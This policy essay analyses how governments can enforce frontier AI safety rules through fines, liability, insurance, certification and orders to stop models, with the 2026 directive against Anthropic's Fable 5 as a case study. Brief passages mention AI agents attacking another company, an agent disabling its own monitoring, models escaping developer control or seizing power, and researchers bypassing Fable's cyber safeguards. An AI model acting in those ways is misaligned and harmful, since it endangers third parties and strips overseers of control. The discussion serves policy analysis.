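The dispute, like the June export directive against two Anthropic models, is also evidence that governments can coerce leading developers. The Department depended on Claude enough to want it for six more months, yet still would not accept two restrictions. A government with that much power could use it to enforce safety rules, but whether it does depends on what it wants from the developer.

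### American and Chinese positions on binding rules

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the AI race. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that September that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. He rejected global governance again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September, after Amodei had called for slower development. The administration's domestic policy is consistent with these statements, since it relies on a voluntary accord for the largest developers and opposes many state laws.

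China officially favours global rules. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for a global system to govern AI.

China also imposes binding rules at home. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must keep prohibited content out of it, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. In this respect, China binds its developers more tightly than US federal law does. But the rules mostly cover what the public sees, so a Chinese laboratory could train a very dangerous model for internal use without falling under them.

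Statements by the American and Chinese governments are not good evidence of what either would accept. China is behind the United States in AI and would lose less from a global limit, so it could call for one out of self-interest as well as concern. American officials may reject global governance and still agree to a narrow bargain with China, and the two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI. Their willingness to let outsiders inspect their most advanced laboratories would be better evidence.

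### Whether one state can safely hold back

The strongest case against restraint by one state starts from the possibility that AI will soon speed up AI research. A lead of a few months could then grow until the other side could never catch up. The winner might gain what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate every other country. A democracy that held back would be trusting an authoritarian rival not to seize that chance, and might not find out in time if the rival did. Holding back could also delay safety research, because researchers learn a great deal from studying the most capable models.

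Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. The last column of the table adds an illustrative case in which racing also endangers both sides. It subtracts 1.5 from each side's payoff if one side races and 2 if both do.

| What the two states do | Payoffs to A and B in the racing view | Payoffs with shared danger |
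|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Only A races | 4 and 0 | 2.5 and −1.5 |
| Only B races | 0 and 4 | −1.5 and 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

In the racing view, A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 by racing against one that races. With the shared danger, racing against a restrained rival brings A only 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by holding back too. But A should still race if B does, so A does better by holding back only if it thinks B is less than 25 percent likely to race. If the shared losses are one unit larger in each case, that threshold rises to 50 percent.

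The reply to the racing view therefore depends on the size of the shared danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of the racing view's assumptions at first and argue that even the winner would face several kinds of catastrophe. An AI with the wrong goals might take control, or a small group might use an obedient one to seize power. A state that expected to lose might start a war to stop its rival. Rapid disruption might overwhelm institutions, or people might gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who finds one far-fetched still has to answer the others.

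Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. They cite analysts who think countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against very advanced AI, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. If coming second is less disastrous than advocates of racing assume, a state has less reason to take the shared risks of racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but think such certainty implausible. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Much of the argument depends on that judgement, which is hard to verify because a state could hide a serious effort in military laboratories. Their case against dropping safety rules to win is stronger than their case for a long pause by one country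 alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can make a rival less likely to race through cooperation and carefully designed deterrence, and more likely to race by racing itself. When American leaders announce that the country must win at any speed, Chinese officials have more reason to expect a race and prepare for one. American developers can then cite those preparations when they argue against being regulated.

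## Fines, liability and the chance of being caught

The usual way to make a developer obey a rule is to threaten it with a penalty. The economist Gary Becker described when such threats work in an analysis of crime published in 1968. Someone who cares only about money breaks a rule if the gain is greater than the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine therefore deters a violation when

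p × F > g,

where p is the probability of a sanction, F is the size of the fine and g is the gain from the violation.

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $100 million by skipping a safety test. If it has a 50 percent chance of paying a fine, the fine has to be more than $200 million to deter it. If the chance is only 5 percent, the fine has to be more than $2 billion. A government can in principle make up for weak detection by raising fines, which is cheaper than hiring investigators. But most laws cap the fine, and a company can't pay more than it has.

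Becker's condition also assumes that the rule applies. A developer that can avoid a regime may respond to a heavier fine by staying outside it.

### Joining a regime and obeying it

A simple model posted online in August 2026 treats joining and obeying as separate decisions. Its author claims no formal training in game theory or computer science and used AI to check the calculations, but the algebra is correct. A developer can join and follow the rules, join and secretly cheat, or stay outside, with these payoffs:

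- Joining and following the rules: V − C − hF
- Joining and cheating: V + G − H − pF
- Staying outside: 0

V is the value of membership and C is the cost of complying. A cheater saves C, gains a further G and pays H to hide its cheating. It pays a fine F with probability p. An honest member is wrongly fined the same amount with probability h.

Following the rules is better than cheating when

(p − h)F > G + C − H.

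The left side is the extra penalty a cheater expects, and the right side is what it gains by cheating. If regulators never punished honest members, h would be zero and this would be Becker's condition. Following the rules is better than staying outside when

V − C > hF.

In the paper's example, V = 0.48, C = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, p = 0.50 and h = 0.06. The unit could be billions of euros. To prevent cheating, the fine has to be above 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02. It also has to be below 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67, because a larger fine would drive away even developers that meant to obey, for fear of a wrongful penalty.

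At a fine of 1.46, an honest member is 0.192 better off than either a cheater or an outsider. The table shows how both margins change when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Advantage of obeying over cheating | Advantage of joining over staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Fine 50% lower | −0.129 | 0.236 |
| Fine 50% higher | 0.514 | 0.149 |
| Cheaters' chance of a sanction 50% lower | −0.173 | 0.192 |
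| Cheaters' chance of a sanction 50% higher | 0.557 | 0.192 |
| Honest members' chance of a sanction 50% lower | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Heavier fines make both cheating and joining the regime less attractive. Better detection reduces cheating without discouraging anyone from joining, and fewer mistaken sanctions both reduce cheating and encourage joining. A regulator with money to spend should therefore improve its investigations before it asks for larger fines, at least if the fines are already within the workable range.

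The author also assumes that membership becomes more valuable as the regime covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity. In the example, V is 0.80 multiplied by the share of that capacity that is inside the regime and credibly verified. The share starts at 60 percent, and membership stops being worthwhile below 36 percent. If a developer with a quarter of all capacity left, the share would fall to 35 percent and the remaining members would do better to leave too.

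### When staying outside pays

A leading laboratory can usually find customers elsewhere, so a payoff of zero as an outsider is unrealistic. The original paper covers only that value, so what follows is an extension of its model.

Suppose staying outside is worth 0.30. An honest member gets V − C, or 0.28, even if it is never fined by mistake, so no fine can make honest membership worthwhile. The developer's best choice is to join and cheat if the fine is below 0.86, and to stay out if it is higher.

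At a fine of 1.46, an honest member gets about 0.19. Joining would be worthwhile only if outsiders lost about 0.11 or members gained that much. Wider coverage could provide the gain, but the regime would have to cover about 73 percent of frontier capacity instead of 36. A fine for breaking the rules can't close the gap because only members pay it. Governments that want to bind the strongest developers have to either make outsiders worse off, for example by denying them customers or chips, or offer members something that outsiders can't get.

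The numbers in the original and the extension are invented, and the model covers only one decision by one developer. It still helps explain what a fine can do under a law like the EU AI Act. A company becomes subject to the Act by selling in the EU, so its outside option is what it would earn without European customers. If it would earn nearly as much as it does now, even a perfectly enforced fine may lead it to withdraw from the EU.

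### How large the fines are

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the limit as a share of the whole corporate group's turnover, so a developer could not lower the limit by selling through a small subsidiary.

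A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue. But the Act counts turnover in the preceding financial year, so if a developer's revenue triples from one year to the next, the maximum fine is 1 percent of its current revenue, or less than four days' worth. In EU competition law, that year is the one before the Commission's decision. If the same applies here, a long investigation would raise the maximum for a growing company.

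The Commission must also keep the fine proportionate and take account of a company's commitments under codes of practice. Signing the EU's code may therefore reduce a later fine, which gives developers a modest reason to sign.

California's penalties are much smaller. A large frontier developer pays up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on severity (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and departing from the developer's own safety framework. Legislators reduced the maximum from the original $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 set penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $500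 million of computing to train, those maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

Newer proposals would impose daily fines. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would allow up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, includes penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A bill announced by the Office of Rep. Lieu would set fines of up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order.

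The table applies these limits to an imaginary developer that earned $20 billion last year and is earning $60 billion this year, or about $164 million a day.

| Law or bill | Status | Highest penalty | Compared with current revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | $600 million (3% of last year's turnover) | 3.7 days |
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 9 minutes |
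| New York RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | $3 million a day for a later violation | 1.8% of each day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | $1 million per violation per day | 0.6% of each day's revenue |
| Lieu's bill | Proposed | $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order | 12% of each day's revenue |

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act sets a minimum fine instead. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before introducing the model. Companies that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, an amount our imaginary developer earns in under a minute.

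Comparing a fine with revenue is only a rough guide to whether it will deter a developer, because deterrence depends on what the developer gains from the particular violation. Publishing a safety framework costs a large company very little, so a $1 million penalty may well be enough to make it comply. Following the framework can be expensive if it requires the company to postpone a release. Suppose our developer would gain $500 million by skipping a test that its own framework requires. If the EU also required the test and imposed the maximum fine, the developer would obey only if it thought the chance of paying was above 83 percent. California's $1 million penalty would not deter it even if it were certain to pay, because it would still keep $499 million. The California rule also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks that are hard to violate.

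A penalty can harm a company beyond the fine itself. The law firm Steptoe says a company could lose the goodwill of people who use AI. An official finding may also help people who want to sue. Legislators can also target individuals, who can't treat a prison sentence as a business expense the way a company can treat a fine. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

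### What a regulator can demand to know

Before a developer pays a fine, the regulator has to find out what the developer did, prove that it broke a rule, and impose a penalty that survives in court. If the chances of these steps succeeding are 60, 70 and 50 percent, the chance of a fine is 21 percent. A government that spares a developer because it needs the developer's models weakens deterrence in the same way as a regulator that never discovers the violation.

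Delay further weakens a fine's deterrent effect. If a company can earn 20 percent a year on its money, a $600 million fine that it expects to pay in three years costs it the equivalent of $347 million today. Some delay is unavoidable under Article 101, because the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

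The simplest way for a regulator to find out what a company has done is to ask. The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

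Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that fails to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Stan also reports that refusing a request can lead to a fine on its own. This applies even to a simple request, whereas in EU competition law a company has to reply only to a formal decision, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer to a simple request. The Commission has to adopt detailed procedural rules for fines under the AI Act, and these could affect how it treats a first refusal.

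The maximum fine for refusing a Commission request for documents is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. If a company expects the documents to reveal a very serious violation, it may have little to lose by withholding them, unless the Commission fines it separately for the refusal and the violation. Requests therefore work best on companies with nothing serious to hide, because they have much more reason to answer.

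The AI Office also has few people to read the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit using the new powers had 36 staff in July 2026. The first round of requests involves more than 30 companies, so the unit has about one person for each. That may be enough to check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, but judging whether a frontier model is dangerous takes specialists, and the unit has to compete with the developers to hire them.

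A small regulator can learn about problems from other people. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies may notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation long before an official does. But they cannot see a model that the developer uses only internally.

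Legislators can also require developers to prove that they are careful. In September 2026, US senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Officials could then act without first uncovering a specific violation. The effect would depend on what counts as reasonable, which Reuters could not establish. President Trump also suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules.

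### Auditors and evaluators

An audit can reveal problems that a regulator would not have known to ask about. RAISE Act 2.0 would require annual outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. A bad audit under the voluntary White House Accord may have no legal consequences.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would give outside evaluators a stronger role. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer and its models, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. If they found an imminent risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

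Tom's Hardware reports, citing Politico, that the draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. This condition is hard to enforce because an evaluator that wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient, even if its contract doesn't make payment depend on the results. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a charge on all large developers. It would then have to protect secrets from more companies, and developers would have less choice over who saw those secrets.

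Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, can see how a company uses its unreleased models. They may also notice a missed test while there is still time to run it. But they cannot impose penalties. The 72-hour reporting duty in Anthropic's draft would alert an authority that could act on imminent dangers, but it might not cover an ordinary breach of a safety plan. A legal duty to report serious breaches would make it riskier for a company to break its plan where its evaluators could see it.

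### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees often know about a violation before any outsider does. If 10 people know and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. With 50 people, it is 64 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real employees influence one another, but they may help explain why large companies find it hard to keep secrets. A developer that replaced many of its researchers with AI systems would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

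SB 53 protects some of these employees. ZwillGen explains that developers cannot stop employees from disclosing information if those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering public health or safety or has broken the law. Staff responsible for the risks of critical safety incidents must receive a notice of their rights every year, according to Morrison Foerster, and a whistleblower is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation. Steptoe adds that employees who suffer retaliation can sue. But legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the law, so contractors who do testing or security work for a developer are not covered.

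The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents themselves within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. A dishonest company will compare the damage from reporting with the damage it expects if it stays silent. Suppose an incident would cost it $100 million in lost business and lawsuits once people knew about it, and hiding it would add a penalty of P million dollars. If q is the chance that it comes out anyway, reporting is cheaper when

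100 < q(100 + P).

With a penalty of $1 million, the company reports only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 99 percent, while a penalty of $100 million lowers that threshold to 50 percent. California's penalty is therefore too small to make a cynical company report an embarrassing incident, although most companies also care about their reputation with regulators and staff.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The victim could have disclosed the incident, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping it secret. OpenAI's disclosure is therefore weak evidence that developers would report an incident with no outside victim, such as an agent briefly disabling its own monitoring.

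Regular disclosure can make such cases harder to hide. In September, a cross-party group of US senators introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In California, however, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules, according to the Legislature's analysis. Developers instead send summaries to a state office, which keeps them confidential, so journalists and rival companies can't help check them.

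### Liability and the limits of a company's assets

Liability lets people who suffer harm sue the company responsible for compensation. These people have their own reason to look for evidence, and the compensation depends on the harm rather than a statutory limit, so it can far exceed a fine. *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million.

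In a negligence case, victims have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, they only have to show that its product or activity caused the harm. Either kind of case can be difficult to prove with AI. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used, and the developer can argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another one. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

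Easier lawsuits would not solve the problem of harms larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is only $200 million. Spending $1 billion to remove the danger would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than it saved. Economists call a defendant in this position judgment-proof.

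Liability therefore works better for moderate harms than for catastrophes, and better for rich developers than for poor ones. A company as rich as Anthropic has a great deal to lose in court, while a small laboratory with a copy of a dangerous model may have almost nothing, so in this respect a leading developer is easier to deter than a laggard. But liability would give neither of them much reason to guard against a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed most of the people who could sue.

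#### Insurance

Governments can require developers to carry insurance, as many require drivers to. If the developer in the example had to insure itself for $50 billion, an insurer would charge at least $500 million a year to cover a 1 percent annual chance of a claim that large. If the developer reduced the chance to 0.5 percent, that minimum would fall to $250 million. Precautions would therefore save the developer money every year, even if no disaster occurred. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer.

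This works only if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. An insurer that charged every developer the same price would not reward care, and might even make developers more careless, since someone else would pay for the damage. A single faulty model could also harm thousands of insured customers at once, which could bankrupt the insurer. Even $50 billion of cover would pay for only 5% of a $1 trillion loss. The mutual insurance company suggested in the survey by Saeri and colleagues might know its members better, but a disaster large enough to ruin one member might bankrupt the others too.

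#### Punitive damages

Courts in the United States can sometimes make a defendant pay more than the harm it caused. These punitive damages can correct for weak detection. If victims successfully sue in only one case out of four, a company that pays four times the harm in that case pays, on average, for the full harm it causes.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for. When a company's carelessness causes a small accident but could have caused a catastrophe, a court would make the company pay for some of the risk it took. Suppose a developer's carelessness has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 million in damage and a 0.01 percent chance of causing $1 trillion. If the developer has $20 billion in assets, it could not pay $980 billion of the larger loss. At a probability of 0.01 percent, that is an expected unpaid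 loss of $98 million. Because the smaller accident has only a 10 percent chance of happening, a court would have to add $980 million in punitive damages to the $10 million each time it did happen to make the developer account for that expected loss.

The proposal would make companies take near misses seriously before a catastrophe. But a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would throw the award off by roughly as much. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation are constitutional, and the award in this example is 98 times the compensation. Congress might be able to get around this limit with a statutory penalty for dangerous near misses, but officials would still have to estimate the risk.

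### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight

Liability can also provide the extra benefit of membership that the model requires. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, suggested a voluntary system of private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and supervise private certifiers, and a developer could ask one of them to confirm that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed when a customer misused its model could not sue the developer in tort for compensation.

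If a criminal used a model to write malicious software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could try to sue the model's developer only if the developer was uncertified. Certification would not protect developers from claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws. Since the protection concerns misuse by customers, it also would not obviously cover an agent that escaped from a developer's own test and attacked the hospital. A certified developer would therefore still have a reason to control its experiments.

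Ball prefers this to a single government regulator because he expects a central agency to adapt too slowly. Several certifiers could try different standards and ways to check compliance, and compete on cost. He argues that frontier developers are a manageable place to start because there are few of them and other companies are likely to copy their practices.

In the extended model, an outsider earning 0.30 would join if protection from lawsuits were worth more than about 0.11 to it. A developer would value that protection highly if it expected victims to win large awards, but would gain nothing by joining if it expected no successful lawsuits. A government that wants developers to accept oversight voluntarily therefore needs credible liability for those that refuse. The House draft that would make lawsuits easier could strengthen Ball's system, while a law protecting every developer from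 liability would remove the main reason to join it.

The main objection is that the system could reward weak certifiers. Suppose one certifier requires two months of testing and another requires a week. If both offer the same legal protection, a developer worried about its rivals will choose the shorter test. The strict certifier will then lose customers until it relaxes its standard or closes. Developers would be protected from lawsuits while taking very little extra care, and victims such as the hospital would bear losses they could previously have tried to recover.

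Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, with the government overseeing the certifiers. This is a reasonable answer if officials can recognise a lax certifier before a disaster. They would have fewer organisations to watch than if they regulated every developer directly, but they would need much of the same expertise to judge the quality of the tests. They could also make certifiers pay part of the damages when a certified model causes serious harm. That would give certifiers a good reason to be strict, though they might charge so much that developers preferred to stay outside the scheme.

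## Orders to stop a model and exclusion from markets

A developer that expects to earn more from breaking a rule than it would be fined can break the rule and pay the fine. An order to stop the model ends those earnings. Suppose a developer makes $10 million a day from a model it should not have released and expects to sell it for 200 days, for a gain of $2 billion. A 50 percent chance of a $600 million fine costs it $300 million on average, so it releases the model. If the regulator can take the model off the market after 20 days, the gain falls to $200 million, and the same chance of the same fine is enough to deter the release.

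With r for the daily profit and T for the number of days before the order takes effect, Becker's condition becomes

p × F > r × T.

In the example, the regulator has to act within 30 days. A regulator that can't raise its fines can therefore deter more by acting faster. A mistaken order does more damage than a mistaken fine, because it deprives customers of the model as well as costing the developer money. A developer can also ignore an order, so the government needs some way to enforce it, such as prosecuting executives or seizing servers.

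### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, the Commerce Department cited national security and barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from access to either model.

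Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Older Claude models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse. David Sacks said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence of it (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

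Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company offered the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear whether the classifier or these commitments did more to end the dispute.

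On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic obeyed the order throughout but objected to it. It said that less capable models, including competitors', could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, hardly any developer could release a new model. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a statutory process.

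### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

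The legal doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But people who use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, send questions and get answers without ever receiving the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not a release, since Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

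Commerce's best reply is that a rival can use a model's answers to train its own, a technique called distillation, so access gradually gives the technology away. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it. It also notes that Commerce applied the order to foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in only a few, including Russia and China.

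Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible, at least on its face. Export law fits model weights best, but a control on the weights alone would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered it.

No court settled the question. A customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Even a weak legal basis may be enough for an order like this, because a company that loses sales every day may prefer a quick settlement to a long lawsuit.

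### Why the order worked within hours

Anthropic is an American company, so its executives, offices and bank accounts were within the government's reach. Anyone who wilfully breaks US export-control law can go to prison for up to 20 years. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had also confidentially filed to go public that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Openly defying the government would have alarmed the investors it was about to approach.

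The models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the company could switch them off without asking millions of users to delete anything. The threat was also credible, because the government had already punished Anthropic that year and stopping these two models left officials and businesses with plenty of others.

The order may also have influenced developers that never received one. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. This was formally a request, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor receive an order.

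A foreign developer would be harder to stop. The United States can't send police to an office in Beijing, though it can tell American app stores and cloud companies to stop working with the developer. Italy faced this difficulty in January 2025, when its data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights it had published.

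A developer willing to withdraw an open-weight model can stop offering the file, but it can't delete the copies that other people have made. Reddie notes that such models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication. A government therefore has to act before publication, when it knows less about how people will misuse the model.

A developer can easily switch off a model it uses only internally, but outsiders may not notice if the developer leaves it running. Customers knew within hours when Fable disappeared, but officials would need inspectors, computer logs or an informant to check whether a laboratory had obeyed an order to stop using an unreleased model for research. Within Anthropic, the June order covered use only by foreign staff, so it would not have stopped American employees from using the same model to build a better one.

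Stopping one model also protects nobody if an attacker can use another. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two tests. Under the narrower test, a government can restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do, while under the broader test it can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same one. The broader test is easier to apply and guards against acting too late, since nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But applying it to a single developer mostly sends that developer's customers to rival developers, so the narrower test makes more sense for an order against one company.

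### How the EU could remove a model

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act sets no deadline for the whole procedure, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | What happens | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | The Commission asks for documents, sets a deadline and sends further questions | 2–5 months |
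| Evaluation | Officials or independent experts test the model | 2–4 months |
| Structured dialogue (optional) | The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding | 0–2 months |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | The developer gives its views and then has to act | 1 month |

The total is between five months and a year. The first estimate is based on the case of the escaped agents, in which the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of July, according to The Indian Express, and was still asking them questions in November. The Commission could sometimes save time by skipping the evaluation, since Article 93 requires one only before it asks for measures to reduce a systemic risk.

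To evaluate a model, the European Commission can demand its weights, its source code and the same access as the developer's own employees, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. It can appoint experts directly from its scientific panel. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the panel is already advising the Commission on the agent incidents.

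Before asking for a restriction or recall, the Commission should normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. This period comes from the EU's general product rules, whose procedural rights are extended to developers by a recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024). If the developer then refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, after giving it at least 21 more days to answer the preliminary findings. The ordinary procedure therefore still ends in a fine, which a rich developer might decide to pay. But its business customers may be less willing to keep building on a model that the Commission wants off the market.

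Even if the developer obeys, a year may be too long. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after Mythos Preview, so a recall could easily come after the developer had replaced the model.

The Commission can act faster, perhaps within days or weeks, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. It can then order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. But this power appears in the Commission's own procedural rules, while Article 93 of the Act mentions only requests. A developer could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators never granted.

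As of early December 2026, the Commission was not publicly known to have used any of these powers to restrict or remove a model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of the rules. That investigation had not publicly moved beyond questions.

### What access to a market can buy

A government that can't reach a developer's servers can still bar the developer from the local market. The threat works if the developer would lose more by being barred than by obeying.

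Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $60 billion and keeps $30 billion after paying to run its models. If a market provides 20 percent of that, the developer loses $6 billion a year by leaving. The table compares markets of three sizes. In each, the government demands a local safety filter that costs $0.5 billion a year, a testing delay that costs 10 percent of worldwide profit, or a long pause in training that costs 25 percent.

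| Market's share of profit | Yearly loss from leaving | Local filter ($0.5 billion) | Testing delay ($3 billion) | Training pause ($7.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.5 billion | Obeys | Leaves | Leaves |
| 20% | $6 billion | Obeys | Obeys | Leaves |
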